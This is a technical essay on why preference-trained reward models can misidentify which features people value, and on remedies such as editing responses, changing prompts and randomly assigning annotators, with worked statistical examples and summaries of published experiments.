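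*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier theory to make the stronger claim that a language model fitted to preferences can rely on spurious features, which predict people's choices without influencing them, even with unlimited data from the same source. One cause is that preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average, and another is that it is correlated with features that do matter. But maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model, a result Pukdee and colleagues summarise. If the model included all the features that matter and the feature differences had full rank, unlimited data would therefore drive the spurious weights to zero, however strong the correlation. The reliance can persist only if those conditions are not met, for example because a feature is missing or the fit stops short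 of the optimum.

Another possible departure is a feature whose presence depends on the answers. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. No annotator had seen the phrase, so it cannot have influenced any choice. But if only one response in a pair has it, the odds that this response was the preferred one are multiplied by (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 16. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited such data would give the phrase a weight of log 16, about 2.8. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, a standard reward model trained on the altered data scored 59.2%, against 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase.

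### Causal confusion in simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave the standard demonstration that a learned reward can be wrong despite high test accuracy. They took simulated robotics tasks with known rewards and generated trajectories by mixing an expert's actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair, trained a small neural network on up to 52,326 of these comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward. Three of the tasks were reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

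| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for these failed behaviours than for the successful ones, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing joint velocities and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved its performance.

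In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs did not help. Nearly every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted the reward almost as well as the absolute distance. As a result, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. This failure is better described as a gap in coverage than as two correlated weights, because the data contained the relevant feature but its learned effect had the wrong shape where there were no examples.

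The researchers also tested the effect of omitting a feature by hiding what happened to the food. Feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but hardly for performing the task.

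Later work has confirmed the problem and sought extra information to resolve it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tied an object's colour to its size during training and swapped the colours at test. If a large red box always beats a small blue one, it is impossible to tell from comparisons alone whether size or colour matters, and the rank condition fails. Their method therefore adds a short reason to each preference, such as that the robot picked up the large box, and trains the reward to explain the choice through features related to that reason. In tests under changed conditions, its reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the alternatives. The method depends on reasons that name the right feature, which annotators' comments on length and detail often fail to do.

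### More data, regularisation and reweighting

An experimenter who cannot design new comparisons has three main options. The simplest is to collect more comparisons of the same kind, which takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels as uncorrelated features would need for the same precision. This works if the relevant features are measured and the linear model fits. At ρ = 0.63, paying for 66% more labels may well be cheaper than writing edited responses.

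Tien and colleagues found that adding comparisons did not reliably produce a correct reward. Increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but in scratching only from zero to 1.3%. In reaching, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% while the true reward of the resulting behaviour fell from −13.3 to −42.7. More data did produce a roughly correct reward in a simulated running task, which they attribute to its reward depending on essentially one feature. In a test they describe as preliminary, they also added comparisons involving the robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds of retraining, but performance remained poor.

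Regularisation reduces variance but adds bias. With 1,000 labels, ρ = 0.9 and true weights of 0.3 and 0.7, a ridge penalty strong enough to halve the estimated difference between the weights shrinks their sum by only 5%. It cuts each weight's standard error from 0.145 to 0.077 but moves the average estimates to 0.38 and 0.58. The overall improvement is modest. If the true weights were 1 and 0, the same penalty would move the averages to 0.73 and 0.23, a much larger error than the noise it removed. The penalty in effect assumes that the weights are similar where the data provide little information to distinguish them, so it suits an experimenter with some independent reason to believe they are.

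More elaborate methods also rest on assumptions. Yang and colleagues note that many earlier penalties require the developer to name the spurious feature, and that penalizing it is risky if annotators do care about it. Their method divides the network's representation of a response into two parts without requiring a named feature. It computes the reward from one part and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts preferences. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 83.0% to 85.6% for mathematics and from 59.7% to 62.3% for dialogue. In the test with the stock phrase, the method lost 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the standard model. These gains in prediction are useful, but they don't show that the division matches what people value, because the comparisons are unchanged.

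Another form of regularisation penalises the optimised behaviour for straying from the training data. When Tien and colleagues tried this with a penalty learned in advance, the robot exploited the penalty as well and did worse.

The remaining option is to give discordant pairs more influence in the fit. At ρ = 0.9, each would have to count about six times as much as a concordant pair for the two groups to have equal influence. If the model is correct, this reweighting is a mistake because maximum likelihood already uses the answers efficiently. Under the assumptions behind the variance table, it raises the variance of the estimated w₁ − w₂ by 87%. Reweighting makes sense when the model is only an approximation, errors on discordant pairs matter most, and the data include enough of those pairs.

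Reweighting is unlikely to reproduce the improvement in the UltraFeedback experiment. If the score differences were normally distributed, the training set with ρ = 0.9 would have contained about 2,150 discordant pairs and the one with ρ = 0 about 7,500. The model trained on the ρ = 0 set therefore learned from thousands more discordant pairs, whereas reweighting only gives more weight to the same 2,150. Reweighting also requires measurements of both features, so it cannot correct for an unmeasured one. If the features are perfectly correlated, there are no discordant pairs to reweight.

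## Editing responses to separate features

A language model can easily write new responses or rewrite existing ones to produce comparisons such as a short, detailed answer against a long, sparse one. Ordinary use supplies few of these comparisons because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, responses that are both complete and succinct are rare.

In the examples below, the true weights are again 0.3 for each supporting point and 0.7 for each 50 words.

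### Asking for a particular kind of response

The simplest method is to put the desired attribute in the instructions. The experimenter asks a language model for an answer with three supporting points in about 150 words, then separately for one with two points in about 150 words. If the model follows both instructions, δ = (1, 0). The instructions need to mention length because when Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 only for more detail, the answers also got longer. A request like theirs would produce a δ close to the (1, 1) of ordinary pairs.

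Two separately written answers also differ in their choice of points, their order and their wording. If these differences are unrelated to the instructions, they act as extra noise. If they shift the reward difference by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated weight on detail shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.25, by the earlier approximation for omitted features. Differences related to the instructions cause bias instead. For example, a model that has to fit three points into 150 words may use a bulleted list, and annotators may like or dislike lists.

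How responses are generated also limits what a whole dataset can reveal. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a dataset's pairs. If the two responses are always equally secular, for example, no number of choices can show whether annotators prefer secular answers. The secularity coordinate of δ is then always zero, so the rank condition fails.

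Movva and colleagues looked for measurable preferences in seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They embedded each response and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few features from a fixed list of 32. About four features were active in an average pair, and GPT-5 wrote a description of each feature from examples. None of these steps uses preference labels, so an experimenter can check which preferences a set of responses could be used to measure before paying anyone to judge them.

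Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start a conversation about values. PRISM sampled responses independently from many different models at a high temperature, which makes the output more random. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four responses with "diverse values". PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses had a fairly consistent style but differed in topic and content. The researchers then estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

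| Dataset | Feature of the response | Prevalence | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | 23% | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses practical steps over advice on mindset | 15% | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Recommends off-the-beaten-path options | 13% | −7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 |

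Movva and colleagues think the sampling methods probably explain why the two datasets measure such different things. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their participants and models, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

The result for sustainability shows how asking for an attribute can go wrong. The researchers read the responses, and the 34-point drop seemed to occur because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. An experimenter who relied only on the feature's description would mistake a dislike of irrelevant material for a dislike of sustainability. The researchers caution that their features predict annotators' choices and may not cause them.

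### Rewriting one response

Rewriting an existing response keeps most of the text the same, which removes much of the incidental variation. The experimenter gives a person or a language model the original response and asks for one change, with everything else left alone. Suppose the original makes two supporting points in 150 words. Adding a third point at the same length gives δ = (1, 0), as before. Padding the original to 200 words without adding a point gives δ = (0, 1).

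The experimenter can also make both changes, which completes a crossed set of four versions: sparse and short, detailed and short, sparse and long, and detailed and long. These form six pairs. It helps to add the same padding sentences to both long versions, so that they differ only in the extra point.

| Comparison | δ | First preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed short against sparse short | (1, 0) | 57.4% |
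| Detailed long against sparse long | (1, 0) | 57.4% |
| Sparse long against sparse short | (0, 1) | 66.8% |
| Detailed long against detailed short | (0, 1) | 66.8% |
| Detailed long against sparse short | (1, 1) | 73.1% |
| Detailed short against sparse long | (1, −1) | 40.1% |

Ordinary responses already supply pairs like the fifth. Any two rows with different values of δ identify the weights, and the remaining rows can test the linear model. If the model is right, an extra supporting point is worth the same in a short response as in a long one. If annotators valued length only when it came with detail, as in the earlier example, the first two rows would be 57.4% and 73.1%. Pairs that change both features can also need fewer labels for the same precision, though annotators may judge an odd combination, such as a long response with little detail, by different standards.

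When the value of detail depends on length, detail has no single weight. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest using the average marginal component effect, adapted from earlier work on political texts. It is the chance that a response with a feature beats one without it when their other features are equal, averaged over the values of those other features. Here it would be 65% if short and long responses counted equally, but 72% if nine in ten responses were long. The analyst has to choose the mix of short and long responses and should report it with the result.

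### Asking annotators or assuming the answer

An edited pair provides evidence about w only after an annotator judges it. Annotators' choices between the detailed short response and the sparse short one would reveal the weight on detail. Many researchers instead assign the label themselves, because they assume the more detailed response must be better. This builds their own belief about which features matter into the reward model and teaches them nothing about annotators. If every pair with δ = (1, 0) counts as a win for the detailed response, maximum likelihood pushes the weight on detail up without limit, whatever annotators think.

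Assumed labels can still improve a reward model if the belief behind them is right. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used such labels in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback and had a language model list the attributes that ought to determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The researchers always labelled improved versions as better than the original and worsened versions as worse. They kept the new pairs that a reward model trained on the original data misranked or ranked with low confidence, then trained a new model on these and the original pairs.

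The researchers also had to deal with a side effect of editing. Clearer answers are often longer, so a model trained on improved answers may learn to reward length. They therefore placed the same two answers after an unrelated question and labelled the pair a tie, because neither answer was now relevant. The answers still differed in length, so the tie signalled that the extra length had no value.

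Training on these ties pushes any question-independent reward for length towards zero, even if annotators' true weight on length is 0.7. In a linear model, if ordinary pairs with δ = (1, 1) are mixed with an equal number of ties that have the same δ, the average preference for the first response falls from 73.1% to 61.6%, and the fitted w₁ + w₂ falls from 1 to 0.47. A neural network can avoid some of this distortion by learning to recognise when an answer is relevant.

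Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons using answers to other questions. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labeled as better. For a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy was 79.1% with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with the new method. The new method scored 84.1% on safety questions, compared with RRM's 73.1%, but 65.8% on difficult chat questions, compared with RRM's 69.2%. The average gain over RRM was larger for a model that reads both answers together, which scored 87.8% with the new method and 82.5% with RRM. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B did the editing, this model's score with the new method fell to 85.2%.

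The improvement suggests that the assumed preferences mostly agree with RewardBench's criteria for a better answer. It doesn't show how much annotators value factuality relative to length, because no annotator judged the edited pairs. The researchers also prove that, with ideal edits, a sparse regression can recover the true reward with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes. But the proof assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one, which isn't true in their own example of clarity and length.

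In one variation, they rewrote a rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style, and labelled the two a tie. This would be especially useful with human labels, because one could estimate the weight on style from annotators' choices between such answers, whereas the tie label sets that weight to zero.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, assign labels in a similar way. They search for variants of a preferred response that a reward model mistakenly scores below the rejected response, then add them to the training data with the original preference label. Having people label the variants would provide new evidence. They suggest that developers could do this, but they used automatic labels because of the cost of human ones.

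An earlier study, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), combined labels that people gave with labels that the researchers assumed. In the main task, people chose between two mushrooms with six features, including colour, smell and weight. They said which mushroom they preferred overall, and also which had the better colour, the better smell and so on. The answers about individual features are direct evidence about the reward weights. But the researchers also asked which features had been important to the choice, and assumed that any feature a person left out was irrelevant. They then swapped the values of the omitted features between the two mushrooms and kept the original label.

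Suppose an annotator prefers the detailed long response to the sparse short one and mentions only the detail. Swapping the lengths pairs a detailed short response with a sparse long one, giving δ = (1, −1), and the method assumes the detailed response still wins. If all annotators explain their choices this way, the original pairs imply w₁ + w₂ = 1 and the swapped pairs imply w₁ − w₂ = 1, so the estimate is (1, 0). In reality, only 40.1% of annotators would choose the detailed short response, so the assumed labels have reduced the estimated weight on length from its true value of 0.7 to 0.

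Peng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people whose rewards depended on one, three or all six features, and who always named the right ones. Using both kinds of extra label, the reward model needed fewer comparisons than with choices alone. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, as one would expect, because most of the features the method treated as irrelevant were in fact irrelevant. They found a similar advantage in a flight-booking task where real people supplied the descriptions of preferences and GPT-4 identified the features mentioned in them.

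In both tasks, however, people were describing rewards that researchers had given them. In a further mushroom experiment, Peng and colleagues taught 36 participants, twelve for each type of question, to calculate a mushroom's score from a given reward function. The results matched the simulations. This shows that people can communicate weights they have been told, but not that they mention everything that influences their own choices. Participants who judged every feature separately took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. Those who chose and also described the important features did not take significantly longer, although with twelve people per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

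### When an edit changes more than intended

Suppose that an editor adds a supporting point to a response but fails to trim enough elsewhere, and the response grows by 20 words. The experimenter records δ = (1, 0), but the real difference is (1, 0.4). The reward difference is therefore

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58,

and 64.1% of annotators prefer the edited response. An experimenter who trusts the recorded δ would estimate the weight on detail at 0.58, nearly twice its true value. If the editor instead trimmed 20 words too many, the reward difference would be 0.02 and detail would look almost worthless. In general, the naive estimate includes the change in every other feature multiplied by that feature's weight, so even a small leak can be serious if it affects something that annotators care about.

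Measuring both features after the edit solves this problem. If the experimenter counts the words and records δ = (1, 0.4), the edited pairs give w₁ + 0.4w₂ = 0.58. The ordinary pairs, with δ = (1, 1), give w₁ + w₂ = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.6w₂ = 0.42, so w₂ = 0.7 and w₁ = 0.3. Each edit doesn't have to change only one feature, as long as the measured differences span the feature space. If every edit leaks by the same amount, the edited pairs can't identify the weights by themselves, but they can if the leak varies from pair to pair.

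The correction reduces precision because (1, 0.4) is closer to the direction of the ordinary pairs than (1, 0) is. With 1,000 answers to the edited pairs and 1,000 to the ordinary ones, the standard error of the weight on detail is 0.12, compared with 0.064 for a perfect edit. Asking the editor to try again is therefore still worthwhile when an edit misses its target.

Measuring features after editing cannot correct for an unmeasured feature. Suppose the additional point also makes the response sound more authoritative, which adds 0.1 to its reward, and that ordinary pairs do not have this difference. The edited pairs then have a reward difference of 0.68, and solving the same two equations gives weights of about (0.47, 0.53), an error of 0.17 in each.

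Such effects are probably common, since even a long list of features misses much of what drives people's choices. Movva and colleagues found that their automatically discovered features achieved, on average, only 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. Some of the remaining third may come from combinations of features that their linear model couldn't represent, but some probably comes from features missing from the list.

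Errors in measuring a feature can also bias its estimated weight. Word counts are practically exact, but it can be hard to say whether a sentence makes a new supporting point. Suppose the length stays fixed, but in 20% of the edits the added point only restates an old one. Annotators split evenly on those pairs, so the overall preference for the edited response falls from 57.4% to 56.0%, and the estimated weight falls from 0.3 to 0.24. If careful readers check a random sample of the edits and find the 20% failure rate, the experimenter can divide by 0.8 to recover approximately the right weight. Using the language model that made the edits to check them would be risky, because it may count its own restatements as new points.

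### Rewriting twice

When a language model rewrites a text, it makes some unmeasured changes regardless of which feature it is supposed to change. For instance, it may correct spelling mistakes or smooth out awkward sentences. *RATE* (2024), by Reber and colleagues, offers a way to adjust for these changes when measuring how an attribute of a response affects its reward model score. The method rewrites each response twice and compares the two rewrites.

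To measure the value of a supporting point, the procedure would start with a detailed response and ask a language model to remove one point. It would then ask the model to restore a point to the rewritten version. Suppose that a point is worth 0.3, and that the first rewrite also polishes the prose, which adds 0.2 to the reward, while the second leaves the polish as it is. The original is better than the first rewrite by only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, because the improved prose partly offsets the lost point. But the second rewrite is better than the first by the correct value of 0.3, since both have the same polish. Comparing the second rewrite with the original also checks whether rewriting itself changes the reward. They make the same number of points, so the difference of 0.2 must be an effect of rewriting. Reber and colleagues thank Nikolaos Ignatiadis in their acknowledgements for suggesting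 rewrites of rewrites as a test of whether the rewrites are perfect.

The cancellation is exact only if both rewrites have the same side effects. If the second round of editing added another 0.05 of polish, the estimate would be 0.35. Rewriting twice also doesn't help when the side effect comes from the feature itself. If removing a point cuts 20 words and restoring it adds them back, the two rewrites still differ by (1, 0.4), and the naive estimate is still 0.58. An experimenter therefore has to both rewrite twice and measure length.

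*RATE* measures what a trained reward model has learned, using the model's scores rather than human answers. Suppose a ridge penalty has given a model weights of (0.5, 0.5). Even with perfect edits, the estimated effect of detail would be 0.5, which is correct for the model but wrong for the annotators. To learn about people's preferences, an experimenter could show annotators the two rewrites and ask which they prefer.

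*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also examines reward models, and tests each explanation with edits in both directions. A language model reads a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference. An editor then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the addition raises the reward model's score and the removal lowers it. For one reward model, 45.6% of GPT-4o's explanations passed the addition test, 43.5% passed the removal test and 35.6% passed both. After the small Qwen3-4B model was trained on the results of such tests, 48.4% of its explanations passed both. A failure could mean that the explanation was wrong or that the edit was poor.

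He and colleagues later used the explanations to correct the reward models. They inserted suspected biases into rejected responses and trained the models to keep preferring the other response. They filtered out edits that seemed to change which response was better, but the labels are again assumed.

### Checking the edits

Automatic checks can catch some bad edits before anyone uses them. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the preferred response in each pair with fixed rules that strip out formatting, filler or overconfident wording. It discards any edit that leaves the response empty or unchanged, and shortens a response only if it was much longer than the rejected one. The edited text must also share enough of its tokens (words or parts of words) with the original, and this requirement is stricter where a small change can make an answer wrong.

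| Type of response | Minimum token overlap | Must keep all numbers |
|---|---|---|
| General | 55% | No |
| Mathematics | 85% | Yes |
| Code | 75% | Yes |

These checks are easy to run but crude. Deleting "not" from a 100-word answer leaves nearly all of its tokens unchanged but can reverse its meaning. The researchers acknowledge that some edits may still remove useful information or leave behind the cue they were meant to remove. For an edit intended as δ = (0, 1), an experimenter should at least confirm that the edited response makes the same supporting points as the original.

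During training, *DynaCF* measures how much each edit changes the reward model's margin between the preferred and rejected responses. If the margin changes a lot, or the preference reverses, it gives the original comparison less weight, down to a minimum of one tenth. It does not use the edited responses as new preference data. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can identify the better response regardless of style, this method raised overall accuracy from 69.0% to 73.1% for a model based on Qwen3-4B and from 72.2% to 74.2% for one based on Qwen3-8B.

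The researchers also tried adding the edited pairs to the training data, assuming the edited response would still beat the rejected one. The smaller model's average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% when these pairs had a low weight in training, and to 73.8% when they had a higher one. This is modest evidence that assumed labels can do harm even after the edits have passed validity checks. Reducing the influence of comparisons is also risky, because if annotators do value length, some of the comparisons that lose influence are evidence of that preference.

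## Changing prompts and assigning them to annotators

Any feature of the prompt alone cancels out of δ when both responses answer the same prompt. Changing the prompt can still help identify reward weights, because a prompt can change how much a response feature affects the reward, and a different instruction can produce responses that the original prompt rarely would. The experimenter can also choose who judges which prompt, which matters when people with different aims write different prompts.

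### When the prompt changes a feature's value

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that features of the prompt rarely just add to the reward. As in their example, suppose that conciseness is worth more in a summary than in creative writing. Let c be the conciseness of a response, and let t be 1 for summarisation and 0 for creative writing. The reward is

r = w₀t + w₁c + w₂tc.

The first term cancels, but the last does not. If one response is one unit more concise than the other, the differences in c and tc are δ = (1, 1) for summarisation and δ = (1, 0) for creative writing. We can therefore learn only w₁ + w₂ from comparing summaries, however many we compare. Comparing two stories that differ in the same way gives w₁, and subtracting w₁ from the sum gives w₂.

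Suppose w₁ = −0.5 and w₂ = 1.5, so annotators like conciseness in summaries and dislike it in stories. Then 73.1% prefer the more concise summary, but only 37.8% prefer the more concise story. A model trained only on summaries could fit them perfectly with weights of (1, 0), but it would wrongly predict that most annotators prefer the more concise story.

The mix of prompts affects both the precision of the estimates and what happens if the model omits the interaction. For 1,000 labels:

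| Share of summarisation prompts | Standard error of w₂ | Weight on conciseness if the model omits tc |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

An even split is close to optimal for estimating w₂. The last column changes even though the annotators' preferences stay the same, because a model without the interaction averages over the prompts used to fit it. Anyone who rebalances the prompts should therefore include the interaction in the model.

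Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's formula is quadratic, with a different best level of conciseness for each task. The same reasoning applies to length. Let the reward for a response of length ℓ be −b(ℓ − g)², where g is the best length for the task and b is the same for all tasks. Expanding the square gives −bℓ² + 2bgℓ − bg². The last term depends only on the prompt and cancels, so the task matters only through 2bgℓ, which is an interaction between task and length. Annotators are evenly split between two lengths when g is halfway between them. If they split evenly between summaries of 50 and 150 words, the best length for a summary is 100 words. If they prefer the 150-word version of a story, the best length for the story is more than 100.

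If each of ten response features can interact with twenty types of task, there are 200 weights. To identify them all, the feature differences must span all ten dimensions within each type of task. The experimenter can reduce the number of weights only by assuming that the tasks have something in common.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) make such an assumption for robots in *Context Matters*, namely that context changes how much a feature matters while a person's underlying priorities stay the same. Distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly matters when it is cold, whether the person cares more about safety or efficiency. To learn the effects of context separately from those priorities, the researchers show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature. If the feature is distance from a laptop, carrying an empty mug nearby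 might be acceptable where carrying a full one would be dangerous. The robot can then reuse what it learned about context for people with other priorities.

With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. However, the simulated rewards were weighted sums of context-adjusted features, which is the form the method assumes. In a further study, twelve people taught the robot their own context-dependent preferences. The experiments involved robot arms carrying objects, so it is unclear how well the method would work for text.

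For text, an experimenter can isolate an interaction by keeping the same two responses and changing only the prompt. The difference between the responses' own features then stays the same, while the interaction terms change. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses prompts that could serve this purpose. A language model receives four responses to one prompt, each in a different style, and writes a realistic new prompt that is meant to favour one of them without naming its style. Annotators may not prefer the intended response, so an experimenter would still need them to judge the responses under each prompt. The new prompt can also change the task as well as which style suits it. If a request for a summary becomes a request for a story, the concise response may lose because it no longer does what the user asked.

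### Instructions that produce different responses

In the running example of detail and length, each supporting point adds 50 words in ordinary pairs. Other prompts may produce other proportions. For example, when users ask for a list, each further point might add only 10 words. With length in units of 50 words, these pairs have δ = (1, 0.2). If the weights are 0.3 on detail and 0.7 on length for both kinds of prompt, the reward difference is 0.44 for the list pairs and 1 for the ordinary pairs. These two differences identify both weights without anyone editing a response.

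This works only if the weights are the same for both kinds of prompt. If annotators value a point at 0.5 in a list, the reward difference for the list pairs is 0.64. Solving the equations as before gives 0.55 for detail and 0.45 for length, which is wrong for both lists and ordinary answers. Because there are two equations and two unknowns, the fit would still be perfect and wouldn't reveal the error.

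An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking the language model for different numbers of points or words while showing annotators the same prompt without that request. If annotators saw "answer in 150 words", they might penalise a longer response for disobeying the instruction rather than for its length.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* how much an instruction can change the available responses. They studied 60 everyday prompts and two broad dimensions of human values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. They sampled responses from 21 language models in the usual way, in sets of four. They also asked one model at a time to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", without naming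 the values.

| Sets of four with at least one response expressing | Usual sampling | Request for diverse values |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Survival values | 30% | 53% |

The figures are averages across models. If we can't learn how people value a traditional response from a set without one, the request quadruples the number of useful sets, which would roughly halve the standard error for the same number of labels. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o classified the responses and the sets may differ in other ways. The researchers also trained language models by four methods and found that, with every method, the models learned preferences for these values better from the more varied responses.

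The Community Alignment dataset uses this method. Its 233,319 comparisons come from people in five countries, so it provides fresh human judgements of responses to a changed instruction. But that instruction altered many features at once, and the researchers did not aim to estimate separate reward weights.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a much smaller human study that changed the prompts themselves. Six annotators made a total of 72 judgements of responses to coding prompts, some in their original form and some personalised for a described user. Each annotator saw both kinds of prompt, both user descriptions and both pairs of models. Even if the 36 judgements for each kind of prompt were independent, the standard error of a difference in preference would be about 12 percentage points, so the study could detect only a large interaction. The annotators judged which response better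 served the described user, not which they preferred themselves, and were told not to judge correctness. No published experiment appears to have changed prompts specifically to separate reward weights and then collected enough human labels to estimate them.

### Who judges which prompt

When people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves, a difference between people can look like an interaction with the prompt. Suppose half of the users are experts, who give technical detail a weight of 1, and the other half give it a weight of −0.5, whatever the prompt. Experts write 90% of the technical prompts and 10% of the everyday ones. In each comparison, one response has one more unit of technical detail than the other.

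| Who judges | Prefer more technical detail, technical prompts | Prefer more technical detail, everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompt | 69.6% | 41.3% |
| A randomly chosen user | 55.4% | 55.4% |

From the first row, an analyst who didn't know who the experts were would estimate the weight on technical detail at 0.83 for technical prompts and −0.35 for everyday ones. Nobody's preferences depend on the question, but users would appear to want technical detail only when they asked technical questions. The annotator's expertise is a confounder because it influences both the prompt and the answer. Random assignment removes its influence on the prompt, so the apparent interaction disappears.

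Random assignment does not reveal either group's weight. The estimate in the second row is 0.22 for both kinds of prompt, which is neither the experts' weight nor the other users'. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that averaging over such differences can hide what particular groups want. If the experimenter also records who is an expert, the same randomised comparisons give a separate weight for each group. Having several people judge the same comparison also helps. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses.

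Whether a developer should want the randomised estimate depends on how they will use it. If experts keep writing 90% of the technical prompts, the estimate of 0.83 correctly predicts how users will react to technical answers. It is misleading if the mix of users changes, or if the developer takes it as evidence about what any given person wants. Randomly assigned annotators may also not know what a prompt's writer needed, and non-experts may be unable to judge a technical answer at all.

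Random assignment also does not separate correlated response features, because it changes who sees each comparison but leaves the feature differences the same. If every pair has δ = (1, 1), random assignment may change p, but every term p(1 − p)δδᵀ of the information matrix is still a multiple of the same matrix. Editing responses can separate detail from length, but if experts judge all the edited technical answers, the weights still describe only the experts' preferences. An experimenter who faces both problems has to edit responses and randomise who judges them.

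### The HH-RLHF experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when annotators' aims and prompts are linked. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has one subset with responses labelled for helpfulness and another with responses labelled for harmlessness. The two subsets also have different prompts, so the original data contain no harmlessness judgements on prompts from the helpful subset. Other researchers had already added synthetic labels for the missing combinations.

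With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, with half the comparisons for each aim. An alignment parameter set the probability that an annotator's aim matched the type of prompt. At 1.0 the two always matched, as in the original dataset, and at 0.5 the aim was independent of the prompt, as under random assignment. The models received the annotator's aim but not the type of prompt.

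All three models started from the same fixed embeddings, computed by Llama-3-8B:

- The base model added the aim to the embedding and passed both through one network.
- The multihead model learned a shared representation of the prompt and response, then used a separate output network for each aim.
- The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the aim from the shared representation, and trained the representation to make that guess fail. This discourages the model from using the type of prompt as a substitute for the aim.

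The researchers tested each model on new comparisons, both where the aim matched the type of prompt and where it did not. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Alignment parameter | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
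| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

When aim and prompt type always matched in training, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched comparisons, and the more elaborate models did slightly worse than the base model. But the more elaborate models gained more once training included some mismatched comparisons. At 0.9, about 3,000 of the 30,000 training comparisons were mismatched. These raised the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than half of its total gain from full randomisation, but raised the base model's by only one point. Randomly assigning a fifth of the prompts would produce that many mismatches, since half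 of the random assignments would match by chance. A developer who can't randomise all the prompts could therefore still benefit from randomising a fifth of them, provided the model's design lets it learn from the mismatched comparisons.

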